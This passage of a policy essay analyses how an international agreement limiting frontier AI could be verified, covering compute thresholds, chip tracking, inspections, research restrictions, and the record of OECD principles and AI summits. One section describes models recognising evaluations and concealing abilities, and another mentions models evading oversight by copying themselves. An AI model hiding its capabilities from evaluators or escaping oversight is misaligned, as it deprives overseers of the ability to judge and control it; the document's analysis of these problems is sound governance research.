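Enforcement could start a war. The draft bases its protective actions on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that it had to stop Iraq from building a bomb, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Members of the AI treaty would promise not to treat a justified strike as a provocation, but China or the United States would be unlikely to keep that promise if one of its own data centres were attacked.

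Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against a danger this large anyway, and that written conditions for using force make misuse less likely. This may be true of a strike on a small country. Between nuclear powers, the threat of force is either a bluff or more dangerous than most of the violations it is meant to deter.

All of these sacrifices are justified only if superintelligence is likely enough to be catastrophic. Many people doubt that it is. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears about AI. Amodei takes the danger seriously but thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and compares the usual way of thinking about it to rolling dice with fixed odds.

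Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably escape human control. Their case for a treaty doesn't depend on that belief, because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Experts disagree about whether the chance is that high. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. The argument also depends on a halt removing most of the danger without creating another of similar size, such as a war over a data centre or a secret project that no outsider can supervise.

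The early stages depend much less on this premise. A government that thinks extinction very unlikely could still want to know how many chips its rival has and when it plans a large training run. Giving advance notice would be a small concession compared with a halt, and it would let both governments practice checking each other's statements before anything important depended on them.

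## How compliance with limits on AI development could be checked

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared uses of AI chips match the owner's description, and they have to rule out undeclared uses, both in known data centres and in hidden ones. For example, if the United States told China that an American company would start a large training run in March, Chinese officials would want to know whether the run was as described and whether the company was planning another, undeclared run. Ruling out undeclared uses is harder, because no single observation can show that something doesn't exist.

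### How many chips a training run needs

An Nvidia H100 chip doing 16-bit arithmetic has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so at an assumed 40 percent utilisation, one chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 29,000 chips for 100 days. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed that size.

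| Size of run | Chip-days | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^22 | 290 | 3 | 4 kilowatts |

The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. Chips can work up to twice as fast with lower-precision arithmetic, so a developer using it would need fewer of them.

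A threshold of 10^26 affects only a few companies, whose data centres use as much electricity as about 30,000 American homes. A threshold of 10^24, where the draft treaty's ban begins, covers many more models, but the 290 chips needed to reach it fit in one room and use about as much power as a large supermarket. Inspectors would have to find clusters a hundredth of the size, and there could be far more of them. Baker and colleagues analyse only uses of thousands of chips for several months, which correspond to the top two rows of the table.

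### What inspectors could observe

This comparison draws partly on Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Reveals | Misses | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Customers and sales volumes | Companies already keep records |
| Satellite images and power data | Large buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips compute | Few | Available now |
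| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips, and how they are connected | What the chips did before the visit | Site design, hardware, customers | Routine at nuclear and chemical sites |
| Security features in chips | Which programs a chip has run | Older chips, and chips with hidden flaws | Code, data and weights | Some exist, but verification needs more development |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Work that fits on very few chips | The intercepted data | Needs development |
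| Training logs and power sensors | Whether a declared run is as described | Runs at unknown sites | Code, data and weights | Needs development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Projects with few, loyal staff | Whatever the witness knows | Available now |

Records of advanced chips are a good starting point because only a handful of companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can make them. Chips are harder to track after they are sold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. If those chips cost about as much as H100s did in 2025, roughly $31,000 each, there were nearly 100,000 of them, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month.

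Satellites can find large data centres while they are being built. But a data centre used to train a new model looks much the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement.

Inspectors who stay on site learn more than those who visit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly proposes starting with continuous physical access to chips, then developing tamper-resistant features in the chips so that fewer inspections are needed.

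Some of the chip features needed to check compliance already exist for cybersecurity. Secure boot stops a chip from starting unapproved software, and Confidential Computing protects data while the chip is processing it. Extended versions of these features could record traces of each program for inspectors. The main difficulty is trust in the supplier. China would have to believe that American chips contained no back door, and the United States would have to believe the same of Chinese chips. Some chip features could also let an outsider shut down a data centre, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

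A network tap avoids some of this by sitting outside the chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and a tap that both governments have examined could check whether the traffic fits the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest need redesigned hardware around the chips.

### Recomputing part of a training run

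To let inspectors check a training run, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals, together with the code and data for each interval. It immediately gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of every file, so it cannot alter the files later without detection. An inspector then picks a few intervals at random, reruns them from the saved weights, and compares the resulting weights with the next saved copy.

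Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 100 of them. If the inspector reruns 30, the chance of missing every false one is about 4 percent, and the check uses 3 percent of the original compute. If the developer has falsified only 10, the chance of missing them all rises to about 74 percent.

Checking a developer's calculations by rerunning them is also harder in practice. The same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips, so inspectors must tolerate small discrepancies, and a developer could try to hide something in them. A developer could also write code or choose data to fool the check, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. And to rerun anything, the inspector needs the company's most valuable secrets. One solution is to rerun the calculations on a small computing cluster that both governments have secured, which would report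 only whether the results match.

Even a log whose entries are all accurate does not reveal a run that the developer left out. To check for missing runs, inspectors can use power sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre did and compare the estimate with the logs. If the 29,000 chips from the first row of the table ran for 100 days but the logs account for only 60 percent of the expected work, the rest could have been idle time or a secret run of up to 4 × 10^25 operations. This check works less well when the threshold is low, because at a site that size an error of 1 percent is enough to hide a run of 10^24 operations.

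Inspectors can't take any of these measurements at a data centre they don't know about, so they would also need whistleblowers. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, a government could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Such a programme could start quickly, but it might take years to expose a secret project. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for 16 years before its first defector reached the West, and a secret AI project could employ far fewer people who might come forward.

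### Would rivals trust the checks?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. Some agreements would need only existing hardware, while others would need a major investment in equipment. Baker and colleagues, writing the same month, are more cautious. They think interviews and whistleblowers could provide some assurance soon, but that cheaters could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues still describe the methods as varying in maturity and call for more research and testing. Their group includes both Chinese and Western researchers, which is encouraging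 because neither government is likely to trust equipment that only the other side's engineers have examined.

Three independent methods that each detect a violation 30 percent of the time would together detect it about 66 percent of the time. In the simple race game between the United States and China, a penalty of 2 deters cheating when detection is more likely than not, so the three methods together would be enough. But real checks are not fully independent, because a government that keeps inspectors out of a building can usually also intimidate the people who work there.

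Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they say that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. In the race game, restraint was rational only if each side was confident enough that the other would comply, so the case for restraint depends heavily on whether their model would work. It looks plausible for large, declared data centres, once the equipment exists, but it is much less convincing for hidden ones, because auditors need to know where a site is to inspect it.

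How good the checks must be depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman (2024) regard competition over superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. If they are right, reliable information about the other side could be enough, without a heavy penalty for cheating. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) emphasises how much AI could amplify a state's power. The greater that advantage, the more a state gains by cheating, and the riskier it is for other governments to rely on imperfect checks.

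Negotiators could also limit the agreement to activities they can detect. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Later that year they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. An AI agreement could similarly cover only very large data centres at first. But it would stay useful for much less time than the test ban, because the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

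### How a compute threshold erodes

*The Closing Window* reports estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today and shows how many H100 chips would be enough to train an equally capable one in 100 days in later years. The last column shows when that number would fall to 16, the size of the largest H100 cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

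| Annual fall in compute needed | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9,600 | 3,200 | 6.8 |
| 10-fold | 2,900 | 290 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 480 | 8 | 1.8 |

If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell 10-fold each year, a government would have to lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP within two years to keep restricting that capability. Its inspectors would then have to look for single rooms instead of 40-megawatt sites.

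The estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a 2-fold to 6-fold improvement a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, possibly ten-fold or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10-fold, but its individual estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it calls the method quite unreliable. The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty. That figure depends on subjective weights for different capability levels. A rate between 3-fold and 10-fold fits most of this evidence, but a treaty that depends on the exact rate would be fragile.

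The erosion might slow under an agreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Small clusters would therefore benefit less than the headline rates suggest. Developers may also find fewer such improvements if they can no longer scale up. On the other hand, there will be more chips to track, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

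Running a finished model is also getting cheaper, though that is a separate trend. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and about 4.7-fold a year two years later. These figures are based on prices, so they reflect competition as well as better technology, and they provide little direct evidence about training compute.

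Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measures the price per completed task and gets a very different result. Buyers' price per task has stopped falling because reasoning models generate so much more text. For verification, the lowest price of reaching a dangerous capability probably matters more than what a typical customer pays, so the 13-fold figure is more worrying. Anyone who obtains a dangerous model will be able to run it with less money and fewer chips each year.

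### Checking restrictions on research

Better algorithms make a compute threshold less effective, so the draft treaty also restricts the research that produces them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by a co-author of the treaty, lists 28 methods inspectors could use to check compliance, including a few that help prevent violations without detecting them. Eight concern secret projects, twelve concern known organisations such as OpenAI, five check what monitored chips are doing, and three aim to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

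For known organisations, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could scan all of a company's code for new training methods and report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would rarely see trade secrets. But inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Companies could also register research plans in advance. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but a company caught doing unregistered research would also find it harder to claim a misunderstanding.

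Scher would rely mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. Other options include interviews, international search warrants, and sting operations in which an agent offers a researcher illegal work. Scher also lists lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

The analysis leaves open which research would be illegal. It assumes that authorities have located and are monitoring most AI chips, and that relatively few people, perhaps tens of thousands, can advance frontier AI. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

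Small experiments are one of the main weaknesses of these checks. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of the innovations took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or about 10^21 operations in total. At the speed in the earlier example, eight chips could perform that many operations in under four days. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a researcher could do much of this work without being monitored.

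Many ideas fail at larger scale, so a cheat would still have to test them at that scale, probably in a large data centre. Inspectors there could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code. Scher considers this check especially valuable because it can reveal the results of secret research that went undetected. It fails if the cheat also has a large secret data centre.

Secret data centres become more dangerous as AI systems take over research. Today a covert project usually needs human experts, who can defect or reveal it. If AI systems could do the work, the project would need little more than chips and a stolen or downloaded model. Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but inspectors could only monitor systems running on chips they know about. Scher suggests preventing the development of models that can do this research, for example by limiting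 computer code to 5 percent of the training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research skill. These limits would also make the models much less useful to programmers.

Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions. Another reason to start with whistleblower channels is that they carry much less risk of political abuse than software on researchers' computers or the review of papers before publication.

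### Testing models and watching conduct

Capability bans and use bans need different evidence. Enforcing a ban on models that help make biological weapons requires testing the models. The US government already gets access to new models for up to 30 days before release, but the White House is keeping the testing framework secret, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*. China could hardly rely on tests whose methods and results it cannot see. Within countries, too, outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). California's frontier AI law partly addresses this. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law requires companies to disclose evidence about risks and gives government bodies the power to verify what they say.

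Models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual or conceal an ability. In the self-replication test above, 3,000 clean trials put the true success rate below about 0.1 percent. If the model recognised 90 percent of the trials and held back in those, only the other 300 would be evidence of its ability, and the upper bound would rise to 1 percent. In practice the evaluator wouldn't know how many trials the model had recognised, and so would have no sound way to correct the result.

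The possibility that a model recognises a test casts most doubt on results that show no dangerous capability, which regulators usually depend on when deciding whether to approve a model. A model that copies itself in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Evaluators can disguise tests as ordinary work, or train a copy of the model to try as hard as it can, but Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. He would treat an unexpected rise in test scores as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

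A limit on training compute avoids this problem because a model cannot change how many chips its developer used. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and Baker and colleagues concede that governments need a separate analysis to show that a verifiable rule reduces the danger. A sensible compromise is to use compute to decide which models need testing, as the EU's rules partly do, and to treat a test that finds no danger as only one piece of evidence.

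Checking compliance with a ban on certain uses of AI requires evidence of how people use it. A company that offers a model online can scan conversations for forbidden requests, and many already do. But a user can disguise a request or switch to a model that runs on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

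Inspecting chips would do very little to enforce limits on state surveillance. Police can run face recognition on ordinary computers, so counting a country's advanced chips would not reveal whom the police track. Evidence of abuse is in watchlists, police records and the testimony of officers and victims. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to see any of this in a country that uses AI against its critics. Courts, data-protection authorities and journalists inside the country therefore have to do most of the checking, and they can do it only where they are free to challenge the government.

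## From shared principles to summit pledges

Governments can agree on AI principles without needing inspectors, and they have agreed on many since 2019. Supporters of gradual cooperation expect these principles to lead to common binding rules. The OECD's AI Principles were the first that governments negotiated with each other, so they provide the longest record for testing that expectation.

### Principles from the OECD, UNESCO and the G7

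The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who builds or uses AI. They should aim for broad benefits, respect human rights and democratic values, be open about their systems, keep them safe, and be accountable for how those systems work. Five further recommendations are for governments, and include funding research and preparing workers for change. None of the ten involves banning anything. The text is not legally binding, but countries that adopt it are expected to do their best to follow it.

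A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's. By December 2023, 46 countries had formally adopted the OECD principles, according to the OECD (2024). Eight of them, including Brazil and Singapore, were not OECD members.

Ministers revised the text in May 2024. It now says that, "as appropriate", people should have ways to override, repair or retire AI systems that risk causing undue harm. The Global Call's example is much stricter, since it would prohibit any system that nobody can switch off immediately.

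UNESCO's members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. It explicitly calls for prohibiting social scoring and mass surveillance, as *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* points out. China adopted it, although its police run one of the world's largest camera networks. The Recommendation does not define mass surveillance, so a government can endorse it and maintain that its own surveillance is lawful and targeted. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

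In its Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, the G7 asks companies not to develop or deploy AI that undermines democratic values, harms individuals, facilitates terrorism or enables crime. Taken literally, this would rule out every general-purpose chatbot, because fraudsters use chatbots to write emails. No company reads it that way, but the code does not specify another interpretation. In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary reporting framework in which companies answer standard questions about how they follow the code.

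### One definition in several laws

Texts like these could lead to binding law in four ways. Legislators may borrow their definitions. Regular reporting and peer review may get governments used to having others compare and criticise their policies. Experts who draft one text may carry its ideas into the next. Domestic groups pressing for legislation may cite a text their government has accepted.

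Definitions provide the clearest evidence. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's. The OECD had adapted its account of an AI system from a university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The table traces the definition of an "AI system" (or "artificial intelligence" in the American statute) through six versions, all of which start from a "machine-based system".

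| Text | Binding? | Objectives of the system | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | No | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Yes | Human-defined | The same three |
| OECD, revised 2023 | No | Explicit or implicit | The same three, plus content |
| Council of Europe's AI convention, 2024 | Yes, for its parties | Explicit or implicit | The same four |
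| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Explicit or implicit | The same four |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Yes, but the state postponed its start | Explicit or implicit | The same four |

The similarity is deliberate. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe says the drafters took the OECD's revised wording partly to help harmonise AI governance worldwide. *Recital 12*, in the introduction to the EU's AI Act, gives much the same reason for aligning the Act's definition with the work of international organisations. Drafters rarely state so plainly that they copied soft law to bring countries' rules together.

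The influence also ran in the other direction. *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained* describes the 2023 revision as a chance to align the definition with rules then in preparation in the European Union and Japan. The OECD adopted the revision a month before EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act. This weakens the claim that soft law leads to binding law, since the EU had already decided to legislate and the OECD was partly adjusting its definition to match. The direction hardly matters for harmonisation, because the definitions match either way.

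Laws that copy a nonbinding text can also go out of date. The American statute still has the 2019 wording, which predates ChatGPT and does not mention generated content. In *Lineage Entries*, a collection on legal definitions of AI by Custis, Walker and colleagues, Walker argues that the old wording can still cover generative AI but that Congress should update it. The OECD can revise a recommendation in months, while a legislature may take years to follow, so countries that borrowed from the same source at different times can end up with different wording.

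Texts that share a definition of AI can also differ in what they require. Software that ranks job applicants is an AI system under every text in the table. In the EU it counts as high-risk, and its provider will have to meet detailed requirements from December 2027. Colorado's act, which aims to prevent discrimination, requires employers to assess the effects of such software. The American federal act coordinates government agencies and puts no duty on the employer. The Council of Europe's convention leaves each party a wide choice of measures.

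Companies seem to accept a shared definition more readily than duties attached to it. According to Custis and colleagues, the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended the OECD definition in its comments on a 2023 bill. When Colorado attached duties to a nearly identical definition, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the law as too broad. Definitions probably spread so easily because accepting one commits them to very little.

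Some of the wording's weaknesses have spread too. Mitchell, another contributor to *Lineage Entries*, thinks the 2023 version is loose enough to cover an ordinary weather forecast. Sun and colleagues found that successive OECD texts blurred the line between an AI model, the trained network, and an AI system, which also includes the interface and other software around it. That distinction would matter for a capability ban. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material, it blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model, because features of the app had brought out the behaviour. If a treaty banned AI "systems" that help make weapons, the company that trained the model and the company that built the app could each blame the other.

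The OECD's revised AI principles and the Seoul Declaration, both from May 2024, ask governments to make their rules interoperable. Interoperability does not require identical duties, so, like mutual recognition, it can save companies money but cannot uphold a common prohibition.

### Reporting, experts and pressure at home

Twice a year the OECD invites governments to describe their AI policies in a structured survey. By January 2024 its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By 2024, 41 of the 46 countries that had adopted the principles had one. The OECD takes this as evidence that countries are putting the principles into practice, and some, including Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye, reported drawing on them in their strategies.

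This is weak evidence of harder rules. Most governments would have written an AI strategy anyway once the technology became important to their economies. The survey also relies on self-reporting by governments, and a country can add research grants to its entry without adding any protections for people. The OECD's own report called national monitoring of AI strategies "still rare". The next full report is due by May 2029, and later ones can be up to ten years apart.

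The Hiroshima framework for companies received an update that drew on additional sources of data as the G7's digital ministers met in May 2026. But Brookings notes that the texts G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention the Hiroshima process. A company that stopped reporting under the framework would lose only some goodwill.

Better evidence comes from California. At the first AI summit, in 2023, governments commissioned the scientific assessment now called the International AI Safety Report. Brookings reports that the incident-reporting provisions of California's frontier AI law draw on that assessment and on a report by the state. California and New York have also coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. An international document thus helped shape binding duties for some of the world's most important developers, although California also had its own expert report and a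 legislature willing to act.

Experts helped to spread the OECD definition. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society worked on the original principles, and the Council of Europe's drafters cited the quality of their work as a reason for borrowing the definition. The OECD has had a permanent network of experts since 2020. At Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the EU set out to build another network around their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.

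Such networks depend on governments wanting their advice. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on access to frontier models before release. It gave the leading role to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and a consultative role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American counterpart of the safety institutes. The process for deciding which models the order covers is classified, so American experts may have less to share with their foreign colleagues.

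The evidence is weakest that domestic groups have turned principles into law. Campaigners use the texts, as the Global Call does with UNESCO's Recommendation. But the best-known binding ban on social scoring, the EU's, did not originate with UNESCO. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation. Brazil's bill would also ban social scoring, but it has not passed. In China, where a UNESCO commitment on surveillance would matter most, no independent group can safely campaign for the government to honour it.

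Companies can use soft law to argue against stricter laws, just as campaigners use it to argue for them. A lobbyist who asks a legislature to adopt the OECD's language may also want the law to go no further than the OECD does.

### Do principles replace laws?

Some critics think that soft law takes the place of binding law. They say a government that signs a declaration gets credit for dealing with AI and faces less pressure to legislate, while a company that signs a voluntary code can argue that regulation is unnecessary. If they are right, countries active in writing principles would probably be slow to pass laws, and unfulfilled promises would probably recur from one text to the next.

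Comparing the governments that hosted the main meetings gives a rough test of the first prediction. Britain held the first AI summit, and Japan led the work on the Hiroshima code. Neither has a general AI law with binding duties for model developers. South Korea co-hosted the second summit in May 2024 and passed such a law that December. France hosted the third and is bound by the EU's AI Act. All four had accepted the OECD principles years earlier, so accepting them did not determine whether a country legislated. Domestic politics seems to explain more, although four countries are too few to be sure.

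The idea that voluntary measures replaced binding ones looks more plausible in the United States. Brookings notes that the June 2026 order sets up only a voluntary scheme and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing under it. The Council of Europe's convention also lets a party rely on voluntary measures for private companies. Both use or allow voluntary measures where binding ones were possible, but showing that the voluntary measures displaced binding rules would require evidence that such rules were otherwise likely. The Trump administration opposed mandatory rules before it wrote the order, so without the voluntary scheme there may have been no access at all.

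The record better fits a narrower version of the hypothesis. Governments have moved definitions into law because they are easy to adopt, but the more demanding parts of soft law, such as UNESCO's line on surveillance, have mostly remained non-binding. Even this narrower version is hard to prove from documents that set no deadline, because their defenders can always say that law takes time. The summits provide better evidence because ministers at one of them named a date.

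### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China and the United States both signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. The declaration prohibited nothing, but the summit brought rival governments together to discuss severe risks from AI.

The table compares the texts that states signed at the four summits so far. For Seoul, it shows the ministerial statement, which contains the promise on thresholds.

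| Summit | Who signed | United States | China | Main promise on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | To build a shared scientific understanding of the risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | To identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | No specific limit or threshold |
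| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary initiatives only |

The number of signatories has roughly tripled since Bletchley, and the texts have become less specific about danger. China signed at every summit except Seoul, where it attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) records. Seoul was the only summit where states promised to work out when a model becomes too dangerous.

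The United States and Britain, which had done most to set up the process, declined to sign the declaration in Paris. Vice President Vance warned there against excessive regulation. Britain complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not say enough about national security. These objections imply that a tougher text might have won over Britain but would have increased American opposition, so the host would have had difficulty satisfying both.

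The United States returned as a signatory in New Delhi, where the declaration asked for very little. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. At first 86 countries and two organisations endorsed it, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. ThePrint (2026) lists Britain and Russia among the endorsers. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs takes note of a "voluntary and non-binding" charter on wider access to AI. In his speech at the summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight and offered other countries American technology.

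In New Delhi, companies promised to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultures. Both promises are useful, and testing in more languages could expose dangerous answers that English-language tests miss, but neither requires a company to withhold a system. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complaining that issues ranging from child safety to loss of control "didn't make it to the official outcome". Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook behind the OECD definition, was more hopeful and thought any commitments at all could begin a process leading to binding agreements.

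Nolan also reports that some policymakers thought the shift from governance to commerce had begun in Paris, and that New Delhi often felt like a trade fair. India expected more than $200 billion of AI and deep-tech investment over the following two years, so as host it had little reason to lead with prohibitions. Another, fairer reading is that many poorer countries were attending on equal terms for the first time and used the summit to ask for access, which they wanted most.

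### What became of the Seoul thresholds

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces the summit's texts, including the ministers' promise. Ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. For example, a model might give meaningful help to someone outside government who wants chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. Both examples closely match red lines that the Global Call proposed sixteen months later.

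The commitment was weak. Ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, nine months away. They did not promise to adopt the proposals, and they put nobody in charge of writing them.

Suppose 200 beginners attempt a harmless experiment that resembles work on a dangerous virus. Of the 100 who have only a search engine, 10 succeed, and of the 100 who can also use a new model, 25 do. One government might call the risk severe if a model at least doubles the success rate, and would stop this model. Another might call it severe only if half of the beginners succeed, and would allow it. Both could sign the Seoul statement in good faith, but without an agreed threshold they would have no common rule.

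The Paris declaration set no thresholds, and the Seoul signatories do not seem to have published a joint proposal for them before or after it. Schwab and colleagues collected prohibitions from a sample that includes at least a dozen of those signatories, and none of the prohibitions defines a capability threshold. The 21-country statement of September 2026 still referred to thresholds that nobody had agreed on.

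Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, and the change of government in Washington a month before the Paris summit would have disrupted almost any plan. Still, this is the clearest case in which governments promised to move from principles towards limits by a set date, then let it pass. It supports the critics' second prediction. The Seoul statement was worded so loosely that no signatory can fairly be accused of breaking it. That is one reason soft law appeals to governments that are unsure whether they want to act.

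The compute thresholds in the EU and South Korea are no substitute, because neither measures how much a model helps with a weapon. The EU had also set its threshold before the Seoul summit, and South Korea set a different one.

The commitments companies made in Seoul have fared better. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the total later reached 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, according to Access Partnership, a consultancy. The framework had to include the company's own thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company was not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below them. This is a voluntary red line that each company sets and can later move.

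Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several others published frameworks, while some signatories missed the deadline. Parts of the idea have since gained legal backing. The EU's code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a commitment not to proceed when risks are unacceptable. So the pledges became firmer where a legislature was already working on AI, while the states' joint promise faded. This partly supports the gradual route, but the legal backing came through EU law and would not have reached Z.ai's users in China, for example, or most American users.

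### The meetings of summer 2026

DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) predicted that the UN's Global Dialogue in July would determine whether New Delhi's principles became enforceable standards. The Dialogue set no such standards, and the other meetings that summer mostly produced new groups of countries.

The United States gathered partners in Washington in June for Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is not binding. In a further statement, the United States and 34 other nations supported growth through AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Brookings reports that experts at a July discussion saw the organization as being for show, with no clear commitments, and noted that it had no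 Western members and few African ones. The same experts questioned what Pax Silica had to offer. If countries split into an American group and a Chinese one, the two groups could adopt separate principles, which would make the OECD's wording less useful as a common starting point.

The G7 leaders moved towards common rules on one subject, child safety. At Évian they called for a safer digital space for minors, with age-appropriate chatbots and coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. They also wanted to replace isolated national regulations with a harmonised framework among advanced economies. Child safety is probably the easiest place to start, because few governments or companies want to oppose it. The EU banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material in the same year. However, the G7 text is only a declaration, and the Seoul ministers had also promised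 to work together.

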